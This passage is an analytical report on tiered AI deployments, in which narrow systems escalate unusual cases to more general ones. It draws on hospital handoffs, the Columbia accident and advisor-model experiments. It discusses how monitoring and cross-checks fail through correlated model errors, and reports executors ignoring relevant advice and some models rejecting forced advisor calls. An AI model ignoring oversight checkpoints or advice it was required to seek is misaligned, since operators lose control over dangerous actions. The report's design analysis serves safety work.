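Software can enforce such a structure by rejecting any handoff with an empty field. Synthesis by the receiver is probably the part most worth copying, because it shows whether the receiver has understood. A general system could restate the case and its proposed action, and the narrow system could compare this with the patient's original message before anyone acts. This check takes an extra exchange and works only if the narrow system can recognize a mistake in the restatement. Singling out synthesis is also partly a guess, since Starmer and colleagues introduced all the parts of I-PASS together and could not tell which ones helped.

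### Sending the whole record

An AI system can avoid compression by sending the patient's original message and the result of every lookup, much as Anthropic's advisor tool forwards a transcript, but the general system still has to notice what matters. The first speakers in the triclosan chains had all read the same six articles, yet on average 53 percent of the units one of them mentioned were missing from another's account. Those speakers relied on memory. An AI system should do better because it can keep the text available while it works, but it can still give too little weight to one sentence in a long file.

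A made-up example illustrates how this affects the choice between sending a summary and sending the full record. Suppose that each of 100 escalated cases turns on one decisive fact. Nobody collected that fact in 10 cases, and the narrow system's summary omits it in another 20. If the general system notices 98 percent of the 70 decisive facts in the summaries, it learns about 69. The full records contain 90, which is the most it could learn from them however carefully it reads. If it notices 90 percent of those, it learns 81. Sending the full record is therefore better unless the general system overlooks nearly a quarter of the decisive facts in it.

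A long record also takes more time to read. If reading it doubles the time the general system spends on each question, the span halves. One compromise is to attach the record to a summary that cites the source passage for every statement. The general system can then check the statements that matter, but a calm summary might still influence how it reads the rest, as a message's tone influenced the listeners in the triclosan chains. An operator could measure how often this happens by having the general system also judge a sample of cases from the record alone and comparing the results.

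None of this helps when nobody collected the decisive fact. For example, a man at the clinic might take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and his latest blood test might show that it is working less well than usual. The narrow system correctly escalates the case and sends everything it has: his request, the list of his prescribed drugs and three years of test results. The general system finds no explanation in them and recommends a slightly higher dose, which a doctor approves. But the man has been taking St. John's wort, a herbal remedy from the supermarket that weakens the effect of warfarin. When he stops taking it, the higher dose of warfarin becomes too strong and he starts to bleed.

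The general system received every fact the narrow system had, and all of them were correct. But the clinic's list covers only prescriptions, and the narrow system had not been instructed to ask about anything else. A more capable general system might have considered herbal remedies, but it would also have needed a way to ask the man about them, directly or through the narrow system, and he might have taken a day to reply.

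The I-PASS study suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers checked written handoffs, they accepted "nothing to do" as a to-do list, and an explicit statement that the doctor expected no complications as a contingency plan. Such entries distinguish a doctor who considered the matter from one who skipped it. An AI system's handoff could likewise distinguish "asked, none" from "not asked". If the handoff had included a line for over-the-counter remedies marked "not asked", the general system would have had a reason to ask about them before changing the dose. But a form can include only the questions its designer thought of. For a case nobody foresaw, the general system needs the permissions and time to gather facts itself.

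## Company data and accident inquiries on centralized decisions

A general system, even one that gathers its own facts, is further from a case than the narrow system that received it. A manufacturer's headquarters is similarly removed from its factories. Economists have measured how manufacturers perform in a crisis when headquarters keeps the hard decisions, and accident investigators have traced how a few senior people can get such decisions wrong.

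### Factories in the Great Recession

*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compares manufacturers that had given their plant managers a lot of authority before the 2008–2009 recession with manufacturers that had not. The data come from two surveys. For the first, in 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The interviewers scored each of the last three answers from 1, if headquarters decided everything, to 5, if the plant manager did. The researchers then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. The second survey, by the US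 Census Bureau, asked managers similar questions about 2005, which they answered from memory, and supplied data on 8,800 plants.

The researchers treated a firm or plant as hard hit if exports of the kind of goods it made fell between 2006–07 and 2008–09.

| Average change in sales per year | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, exports did not fall | −2.8% | −3.5% |
| Ten countries, exports fell | −11.0% | −8.2% |
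| US plants, exports did not fall | −5.8% | −6.3% |
| US plants, exports fell | −11.1% | −8.0% |

Among hard-hit companies, decentralization was worth about three percentage points of sales a year. It made no clear difference at other companies. The gap between decentralized and centralized companies first appeared in 2008 and closed after roughly five years.

Aghion and colleagues explain the gap with a small model. A plant manager knows the local market but sometimes prefers a choice that isn't the most profitable one. Headquarters can watch the early results and overrule him. Write *q* for the chance that his preferred choice is wrong for the firm, *k* for what that choice costs, *P* for the chance that headquarters recognizes it from the results, and *C* for the cost of watching. Central control then gains the firm

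*P* × *q* × *k* − *C*.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *k* is 100 and *C* is 10. If headquarters recognizes 80 percent of bad choices (*P* = 0.8), central control gains 6. In a crisis, results vary for reasons unrelated to the manager, so *P* might fall to 0.4, and central control then loses 2. But a crisis can also widen the conflict of interest, for example if the profitable choice is to lay off the manager's own staff. If *k* rises to 150, central control is again better, by 2. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is stronger.

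The data favor the first effect, which makes local information more valuable. Decentralized plants had the largest advantage over centralized ones in industries where firms added and dropped products at an increasing rate. When the analysis accounted for this turnover, the link with falling exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. Authority over sales and new products, which depend on knowing customers, also mattered more than authority over hiring and investment.

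Nobody assigned firms to be centralized or decentralized at random, so something else about the decentralized firms might have protected them. The researchers tested several other explanations, including better management and fear of bankruptcy, and none explained the result. In the US data, the effect was just as large when they compared only plants of the same firm. They expect decentralization to be the wrong choice in many environments.

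A plant manager is an awkward comparison for a narrow AI system. A manager can work out what to do when customers stop ordering one product and ask for another, but a narrow system may handle only the conditions it was trained on. The study is therefore better evidence against having a general tier decide cases from summary figures, as a distant headquarters does, than for giving narrow systems more freedom in unusual times, which it supports only weakly.

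### When one decision affects another

Central control has an obvious use when decisions have to fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a firm with two divisions. Each division wants its decision to suit local conditions and also to match the other division's decision. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the decisions and *θ*₁ is what would suit the first division's local conditions, that division loses

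(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ* × (*d*₁ − *d*₂)²,

where *δ* measures how much coordination matters. The second division's loss has the same form.

Imagine two branches of a clinic that share a courier for blood samples. Patients at one branch would like it to open ten minutes later than the standard time, and patients at the other would like ten minutes earlier, but the courier loses time if the branches open far apart. The total loss depends on who decides and what they know:

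| Importance of coordination (*δ*) | Each branch ignores the other | Each branch allows for the other | Center with no local knowledge | Center with full local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 61 | 200 | 57 |
| 1 | 800 | 178 | 200 | 160 |

When the decisions are independent (first row), a center can't improve on the branches and will do worse if it lacks local knowledge. When they are closely linked (last row), even a center without local knowledge that makes both branches open at the standard time does far better than two branches that ignore each other. But branches that know each other's situation and allow for it get most of the possible benefit without a center, and a center beats them only if it is well informed.

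Alonso and colleagues assume that managers care mainly about their own divisions and can distort what they report. In the example, when *δ* is 1, a fully informed center would have the first branch open 2 minutes late and the second 2 minutes early. Given the second branch's opening time, the first branch's manager would prefer to open 4 minutes late, and so has a reason to exaggerate what the branch's patients want. The paper finds that as coordination becomes more important, reports to headquarters become less informative and communication between divisions becomes more informative. Decentralization can therefore work better even when coordination matters a great deal. But the paper also finds that managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so headquarters can end up better informed about local conditions than the managers are, although it observes nothing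 itself.

Narrow AI systems can send the general tier records that it can check, which leaves less room for exaggeration (unless developers reward each system only for its own results). The argument for deciding linked cases centrally is therefore stronger in a tiered deployment than in the paper. Most prescription renewals are independent of one another, so the general tier can add only better judgment. During a drug shortage they become linked, because each renewal uses stock that another patient may need more urgently. But each renewal can still look routine, and the narrow systems escalate only cases that look unusual. To coordinate renewals, the general tier would also need to see stock levels and the flow of ordinary renewals.

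### The requests for pictures of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. At launch, a piece of insulating foam, 21 to 27 inches long according to a NASA teaching case (2011), had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the return, hot air entered through the damage and melted the wing's structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines how NASA dealt with the strike during the 16-day flight. The engineers, who noticed an unusual case, correspond to the narrow tier, and the Mission Management Team, led by Linda Ham, corresponds to the general tier.

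The engineers noticed the strike the next day while reviewing film of the launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit the shuttle so late in its ascent. No camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. The group's chair asked a senior manager, Wayne Hale, for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. Hale agreed to look into it.

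Over the following weekend, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Its results suggested that the foam had gone through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model had overstated the damage in tests and ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests had used small debris, and by the Board's best estimate the foam was 400 times larger. The engineers used a similar model, based on ice, for the front edge of the wing, where the foam had actually hit. It predicted a hole at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. They judged that the edge would hold because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did a further analysis.

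Little of this uncertainty reached the managers. Spaceflight Now reproduces the Board's transcript of a management team meeting on January 21, which contains the first recorded official discussion of the strike. The team first discussed the shuttle's excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Then Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight, reported a hit somewhere on the front edge of the left wing and said engineers were planning an analysis. Ham answered that the strike made no difference to the current mission, since "there is not much we can do about it".

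The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures. Ham ended the effort to get them on January 22. She had asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures and found nobody who did, but she had not asked the engineers assessing the damage. They had sent their request through NASA's engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it as something the engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. Nobody answered an e-mail asking whether the astronauts could inspect the wing themselves. The engineers then had to show that the wing was damaged without using pictures, which could have revealed the damage.

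The managers also had a schedule to protect. Ham was due to help run the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if foam was a serious danger. That delay could hold up a part of the International Space Station due in February 2004. The Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch. It also described a workforce in which nobody wanted to say that a date was impossible, much like the employee silence that Milliken and colleagues studied. Ham's belief that nothing could be done was probably wrong. NASA's later analysis for the Board found that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

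In most of the hospital studies, the main problem was that the lower tier failed to call for help. At NASA, the lower tier asked for information that would have taken fairly few resources to get, but the upper tier refused because nobody had yet proved the danger that the information might have revealed. A designer can reduce this risk by letting narrow systems request more evidence without first showing that a case is serious, and by recording who refused a request and why.

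A single accident can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights for which visible evidence exists, and the earlier shuttles had returned safely. Nobody knows how many other requests NASA managers turned down without harm. The inquiry also does not show that the engineers should have made the decision themselves. They had concluded from their own analysis that the wing would hold, so they needed the pictures more than the authority to decide.

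Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge what came before it. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterward the plant had an accident, and the inspectors returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow argues that investigators tend to blame whatever conditions they find, and that nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions but no accident.

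### Central and local control at once

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four things that went wrong there. Together, the four produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening.

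In Perrow's terms, the plant was complex, because its parts could affect each other in ways nobody had foreseen. It was also tightly coupled, because its processes were fast and had little slack, so one failure could set off the next before anyone stepped in. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to consult and only the people at the top see the whole system. But only the people close to the process can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures, so complex systems need local control. Perrow thinks it is difficult and perhaps impossible to have both. He would redesign, scale back or abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind.

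A tiered deployment handles routine cases locally and unusual ones centrally, but the unusual cases are those for which Perrow most wants local judgment. Escalation can still work if the cases can wait. A clinic has hours to decide about most renewals, which is long enough for the general system to get more facts from the narrow one. A system that controls a drug pump may have only seconds, and escalation is a poor safeguard for such work however good the general tier is.

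Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe an organization that seems to manage both kinds of control. They spent time aboard US aircraft carriers, where young and mostly inexperienced crews land jets on a short, moving deck. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Nobody punishes a sailor for a false alarm, and superiors often publicly praise one who was right. Units plan the next day's flights by negotiating with each other, and a senior officer gives an order only if they deadlock, which is rare.

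People can easily lose the habit of questioning a superior. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the US submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat in part because two crew members did not question their commander's actions, although their jobs required them to.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that aircraft carriers don't refute Perrow's theory, because they are not tightly coupled. A carrier can delay or divert its planes in peacetime, when the researchers were aboard. The sailor also has the authority to stop a landing but not to order one. Where decisions interact, local initiative can cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable each made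 decisions without knowing how they would combine.

The sailor's one-way authority is the easiest part for a tiered deployment to copy. Any narrow system could have the right to stop without punishment from the tiers above. The deck crew can use this right freely because a plane that can't land can usually fly around and try again. When a prescription system stops, the patient's remaining tablets provide a similar fallback for a day or two. Giving the narrow system authority to *act* in unusual cases would be a much larger step, and the carrier example doesn't support it.

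### One error that reaches everyone

A small general tier can spread a single error across the whole deployment. Suppose a manufacturer issues an ambiguous notice about a drug, and 100 clinics have to decide whether patients should stop taking it. If each clinic decides independently with a 2 percent chance of error, two clinics will be wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more are wrong is about 1 in 29,000. If one general system decides for all of them with a 1 percent chance of error, the average falls to one clinic, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 are wrong.

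If harm grows in proportion to the number of clinics that make a mistake, the central decision is better. But harm may grow faster than that. Nearby hospitals can treat the patients who fall ill when two clinics are mistaken, but they might not cope with patients from a hundred. A mistake made by all 100 clinics is also harder to spot than one made by two, because no clinic gives a different answer and their agreement makes the answer look right. Answering one question for everybody is the quickest way to clear a surge of identical escalations, but it carries both risks.

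The comparison makes the decentralized clinics look better than they are if they all run copies of the same narrow system, because their errors would not be independent either. But a mistake in the general tier also affects narrow systems that have nothing else in common. Similarly, having three engines protects a plane against a random fault in one of them, but not against a mistake that someone makes on all three. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a Lockheed L-1011 whose three engines lost oil pressure at the same time because mechanics had left the seals off the oil plugs in every one.

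Rochlin and colleagues describe how the Navy limits this risk. Four engines control the cables that catch a landing plane, and a separate team in a separate compartment sets each one by hand for the plane's weight. Only an error from the control tower could make all four settings wrong, so the Navy concentrates additional cross-checks there. As many as a dozen people listen in on the settings. On the carrier Enterprise, no recorded error had caused the loss of an aircraft in about a million settings over 250,000 landings.

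The equivalent in a tiered deployment would be to check a general system's answer more carefully the more cases it will affect. Before applying an answer everywhere, an operator could have a second system from a different developer review it, or try it at a few clinics first. The second system helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI models' errors overlap.

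### One outage that removes help from everyone

The general tier can also stop answering, as has already happened in real systems. In the earlier example, the narrow tier handles a million cases a day and escalates 20,000, of which 8,000 are unusual, to a general tier that can settle 25,000. A six-hour outage leaves 5,000 escalations without an answer. If the narrow systems fail open, they will act on the escalated cases themselves, including about 2,000 unusual ones. If they fail closed, all 5,000 patients wait, including 3,000 whose cases were routine. Once the general tier is back, it needs a full day to clear the backlog.

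A tiered deployment is more robust than a single general system that does everything, because the same outage would stop 250,000 cases in the single system instead of 5,000. It is less robust than a deployment in which each group of narrow systems has its own supervisor, because one outage would then affect only one group.

Using two general tiers from different providers would solve the problem only if each could handle the full load alone. If each is down 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But if the operator splits the existing capacity between them, then when one fails, the other can settle only 12,500 of the 20,000 cases that arrive each day, and the backlog grows by 7,500 a day. To keep up alone, each would need capacity for 20,000 cases a day, so both would normally run at no more than half capacity. Rochlin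 and colleagues call this strategy "stressing the survivor", and the Navy uses it on the ship's bridge, among other places. An operator under pressure to cut costs would see half the capacity sitting idle.

It is also hard to guarantee that problems will occur independently. Both providers might rent space in the same data center, and a storm that floods a region could fill the queue with unusual cases while cutting the connection to the systems that should handle them.

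Carriers have too little room for a full set of spares, so the Navy relies mainly on people who can take over a second job in an emergency. The ship has only one center for directing combat, but each of the center's tasks has a backup elsewhere on the ship or in the battle group. A clinic could likewise have its doctors or a less capable model stand in for the general tier with narrower authority. The stand-in could hold a renewal or arrange an appointment, for example, but not change a dose. Backups like these need practice, so the Navy trains its crews continually. An operator could give its backup practice by sending it a small share of ordinary escalations every day, which would also show whether the backup still works.

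## Experiments on AI models that ask stronger models for help

In some pairs of language models, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one. These pairs provide more direct evidence about AI systems than ships and factories do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers such a pairing as its advisor tool. Since 2025, other researchers have tested whether models ask for help at the right moments, and what happens when something else decides for them.

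### How the advisor tool works

The four main classes of Claude models, from cheapest to most capable, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. A developer chooses one model, called the executor, to carry out the task and another, at least as capable, to advise it. Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes the steps.

The executor works normally, reading files, searching the web or running commands. It can call the advisor at any point, but it can't include a question or any other text in the call. Anthropic's server then sends the advisor the full transcript, including the developer's instructions, all the earlier steps and the results of every lookup. The advisor has no tools, so it can't look anything up or change anything. The server returns only its advice, usually 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), without the advisor's reasoning. The executor then continues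 the task. Because the executor doesn't write a summary for the advisor, the decisive fact can't be lost in a bad one, but the advisor still lacks any fact that nobody collected, as in the warfarin case.

The tool also makes it harder for developers to oversee what the advisor recommends. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the advice is encrypted, so the executor receives it but the developer cannot read it. To read the advice, a developer has to choose an older advisor, such as Opus 4.8.

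If the advisor is overloaded, takes too long or receives a transcript that exceeds its limit, the executor gets an error message and continues without advice. Calls to the advisor also count toward the same usage limit as the developer's other calls to that model, so heavy use elsewhere in a company could cut off the advice. A developer who wants the executor to stop when it can't get advice could have the program that carries out its actions check for the error and refuse to continue.

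### What the advisor added

Anthropic released the tool in April 2026 and reported results from its own tests in *The advisor strategy* (2026). The largest gain was on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7 percent of them alone and 41.2 percent with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The pair cost 85 percent less per task than Sonnet 4.6 working alone but scored 29 percent lower, which implies a score of about 58 percent for Sonnet.

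On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, an Opus 4.6 advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9 percent. But the run with the advisor also turned off the extended reasoning that Sonnet used when it worked alone, and added Anthropic's recommended instructions for coding. Some of the saving may therefore come from turning off the reasoning.

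By mid-2026 Anthropic was recommending Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, the pair reached about 92 percent of Fable 5's score at 63 percent of the cost, with roughly one call to Fable 5 per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. The podcast SuperDataScience reported that Sonnet 5 alone passed over 75 percent of the 482 tasks, at a cost of 75 cents per task. If Fable 5 passed 90 percent, for example, the pair would have passed about 83 percent, and the advisor would have closed only about half the gap between the two models.

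Anthropic also notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. In *Claude models explained*, it generally advises customers to start with the most intelligent available model and test cheaper ones later. More capable models often finish a task in fewer steps, so they can cost less per task even when each token costs more. A company that followed this advice might never build a narrow tier.

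All these scores measure how well systems handle difficult tasks, but not how much harm their failures would cause. A benchmark counts each failure equally, whether it produces a harmless error message or deletes customer records. An advisor also raises the score by solving problems that the executor finds hard, but a dangerous case can look easy. Renewing the fainting patient's tablets takes one step, and a system could do that perfectly without noticing any reason to ask for help. The results show that a stronger model's advice helps with hard tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that a cheap model would ask for it when a patient's safety was at stake.

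### Asking too little, too early or too often

Executors often ask the advisor for too little help, even on hard work. Anthropic reports this problem in some areas, especially coding, and has tested two remedies. One is a short reminder if the executor hasn't called the advisor by its second turn. The other is an instruction to call the advisor before making any change, such as editing a file.

| Executor | Remedy and type of work | Effect on score |
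|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Reminder | About +7 points |
| Sonnet | Reminder | No measurable effect |
| Opus | Reminder | Slightly lower |
| Haiku | Instruction, on coding | About +7.5 points |
| Haiku | Instruction, on web research | About −4 points |
| Opus | Instruction, on tasks where it asked too rarely | +7 to +10 points |
| Opus | Instruction, on a mix of tasks | Roughly no change |

The reminder could also do harm. A reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points where executors had normally made their first call at the seventh turn or later. An advisor consulted that early has little to read, and the early call can replace a better one later. On Opus, the instruction led to needless calls on tasks whose first step required no planning. The same pressure to escalate can therefore help a model on one kind of work and hurt it on another, so operators have to test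 each combination of model and task.

The instruction is still the more interesting remedy for safety because it depends on what the executor is about to do, which it can observe, instead of on how likely it is to be wrong, which it estimates badly. Anthropic describes the instruction as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A clinic could similarly require a consultation before any change of dose, however simple the change looked. But the executor may not follow an instruction in a prompt. Anthropic provides no setting to force or cap advisor calls in Claude Code, its programming product, and several of its newest models also reject forced calls through the developer interface. The developer's own program would have to enforce the checkpoint.

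Independent tests also find that models ask too little when they have to notice the problem themselves. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks, with three to five gaps created in each. For example, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The model could ask a simulated person, who supplied the missing detail only if the question was about a real gap.

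Four leading models of early 2026 each had three attempts at every task. With all the information supplied, they solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks. When they had to ask for missing details, they solved 5 to 39 percent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 percent of the programming tasks. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61 percent of the missing details and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14 percent. The test is harsher than most real work, because overlooking one missing detail makes the whole task fail. It also measures whether a model notices missing information, which is only one reason to escalate.

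When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database request but no access to the database, it found 11 percent of the gaps instead of 61 percent, because most became visible only once work had begun. This is a problem for any deployment that decides whether to escalate by reading only the incoming message. The fainting patient mentions her symptom in the message, but a dangerous combination of drugs might appear only when the system opens her record. The deferral rule therefore has to keep running while the narrow system works. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

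In other experiments, models make the opposite error and ask for help too often. In the question-answering test by You and colleagues, models consulted an expert even when doing so guaranteed a loss, and they hardly responded to the expert's accuracy. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent, asking should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Yet telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased asking in five of the seven, by up to 23 points. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related bias toward using tools in all six models they studied. When they canceled this bias inside the models, needless calls fell and overall accuracy rose, with almost no loss on cases where a call was needed.

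The two sets of results are compatible. You et al. offered help with every question, so the model only had to choose between two options. In the programming and database tasks, the model had to interrupt its work and recognize that something was missing. A narrow system that looks cautious in the first kind of test could still miss most of the cases where it needs help in the second.

A model that looks well calibrated on average can also be overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80 percent against 78 percent), but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some moderation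 decisions.

### Help in unfamiliar surroundings

A narrow system most needs help with cases unlike those in its training. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (*Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, 2025) tested this with maze puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. They trained a "novice" on one version of a task, then moved it to an unfamiliar version, such as a maze of a different size, where an expert that had mastered that version could help. At each step, a separate rule decided whether the novice or the expert would act, so control could pass to the expert and later return to the novice. The rule had to work without any practice with the expert.

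The researchers compared 23 ways of making such a rule in 19 environments, and none was best in more than three. Handing over at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules based on the novice's confidence did better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19, although such detectors are designed for this situation.

When the researchers trained a rule with access to the expert and the unfamiliar tasks, it performed substantially better in 10 environments. Rules trained this way generally worked better if they used the scene itself and not only the novice's internal signals. The novice had apparently learned little about its own limits from training on tasks it could already do. These were small systems in simulated worlds, and language models are trained on far more varied material. But the result supports building a separate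 monitor that reads the case, and training it on cases the narrow system handles badly.

### Taking the decision away from the executor

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, built a controller to decide when Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, should consult the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The controller considers how far the task has progressed, whether Flash's latest output contains an error and whether Pro has already helped, but not how confident Flash is. These factors give 24 possible situations. From training tasks, the controller learns in which of them a consultation raises the chance of success by more than a set amount. This is close to Chow's rule, except that the controller learns from results how much asking helps.

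On 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers compared several ways of choosing the moment:

| What decides when to ask | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The cheaper model itself | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Fixed rule (start, end, when stuck) | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
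| Learned controller | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Stronger model does all the work | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

When the cheaper model decided for itself when to ask for help, it asked less than once every two tasks, and usually late. Yet it gained about as much from those requests as the random rule did from six times as many. The model seems to have had some ability to detect when help was useful, but its threshold for asking seems to have been far too high.

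The learned controller did better than the fixed rule here and on a customer-service test, but only equaled it on a more varied set of computer tasks. The controller appears to work best where similar situations recur, as they would in a tier of narrow systems. The evidence comes from one pair of models and small sets of tasks. The controller was also trained on the same kinds of tasks it was tested on, so how it would do on a new kind is unknown.

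Sowietzki and colleagues also tested raising the price of a consultation. At the highest price, the controller asked for help 44 percent less often and the total cost fell by 25 percent, but the share of tasks solved dropped from 48.0 to 29.3 percent, which erased more than half of the gain from having the advisor. Consulting the advisor at every opportunity, up to ten times per task, solved about 55 percent of tasks for about $28. The extra $6 would be well worth paying for work in which mistakes are expensive.

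Even with the learned controller's better timing, the pair still failed some programming tasks, and in 58 percent of those failures the main problem was that the executor ignored relevant advice. On the customer-service test, it ignored less than 7 percent of the advice. A general tier that only advises can therefore receive the right case and give the right answer without changing what the narrow system does. For dangerous actions, it is safer for the general system to send a decision and for the narrow system to lack permission to do anything else.

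Other researchers have tried to improve the timing of escalation. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, has a small model estimate its chance of success as it writes an answer and hand the task to a stronger model if the estimate falls too low. In a test with two coding models, this did better at equal cost than waiting for the small model to finish before deciding, though it still relies on the model's estimate of itself. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) instead puts a separate layer around an unmodified agent and adjusts the threshold for escalation as results arrive, to keep the share of missed escalations below a chosen limit.

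### Routers that send nearly everything up

Many companies choose a model before any work begins. A router does this based on the request, while a cascade runs the cheap model first and then determines whether to try a stronger one. Sowietzki and colleagues included both in their programming test. RouteLLM, a well-known router, solved 30.0 percent of tasks for $25.03, so it solved fewer tasks than the learned controller and cost more. With a cascade, checking and repeating work can cost more than the cheap model saves. AutoMix, a cascade, solved 52.0 percent of tasks but cost $59.68, more than using the stronger model for everything.

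Routers also tend to choose the strongest model more often as the budget grows. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied this in *When LLM Routers Overpay* using RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. With a generous budget, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4. A perfect router, given each model's result in advance and choosing the cheapest model among those tied for the best result, would have sent it fewer than 20 percent of requests.

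The reason is that trained routers had learned to give a small bonus to models that were better on average. This bonus could often decide the choice, because models with different prices did equally well on 94.7 percent of the requests. Lai and colleagues showed that random errors in a router's scores would favor the expensive model in only half of these ties. When they added a small bonus of this kind, the router chose the expensive model in 79.3 percent of them. They propose training the router to prefer the cheaper model whenever the expected results are about the same.

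Sending routine requests to the strongest model does no direct harm, but it fills the general tier with needless escalations. If the narrow systems escalate more and more of these requests, the deployment in effect becomes one general system with an unused narrow tier. A tight budget keeps the tiers in use, so the deployment could lose them as prices fall, even if no one decides to remove them.

Routers also need upkeep. RouteLLM can work with a new pair of models without retraining, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that it works less well when the two new models differ from each other in different ways than the old two did. The operator also has to reset RouteLLM's threshold when the price gap between the models changes. Even a router suited to its models may achieve only a small part of the possible gain. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How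 Long You Let Them* (2026), a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 14 to 28 percentage points, but a practical one achieved only 14.1 percent of the available improvement.

### When the second model makes the same mistake

Even if the narrow system asks for help, or the general system checks all its work, the check can still fail if both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In a larger set, with 349 models and more possible answers, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

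Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the advice to buy the two tiers from different developers. Using different developers should still help, but less as both models improve.

A hypothetical example shows how the overlap affects a check. Suppose a narrow system gets 100 cases wrong, and the general system would get 40 of them wrong too. The general system checks each case by working out its own answer and comparing the two, so an error passes only when both systems give the same wrong answer. If their answers matched in a third of those 40 cases, about 13 errors would pass. If they matched in 60 percent, 24 would pass.

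Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it made the same mistakes. A general system checking a narrow one is also usually the more accurate of the two, so its approval rate would overstate the narrow tier's accuracy. An operator needs some cases for which people have independently established the right answer.

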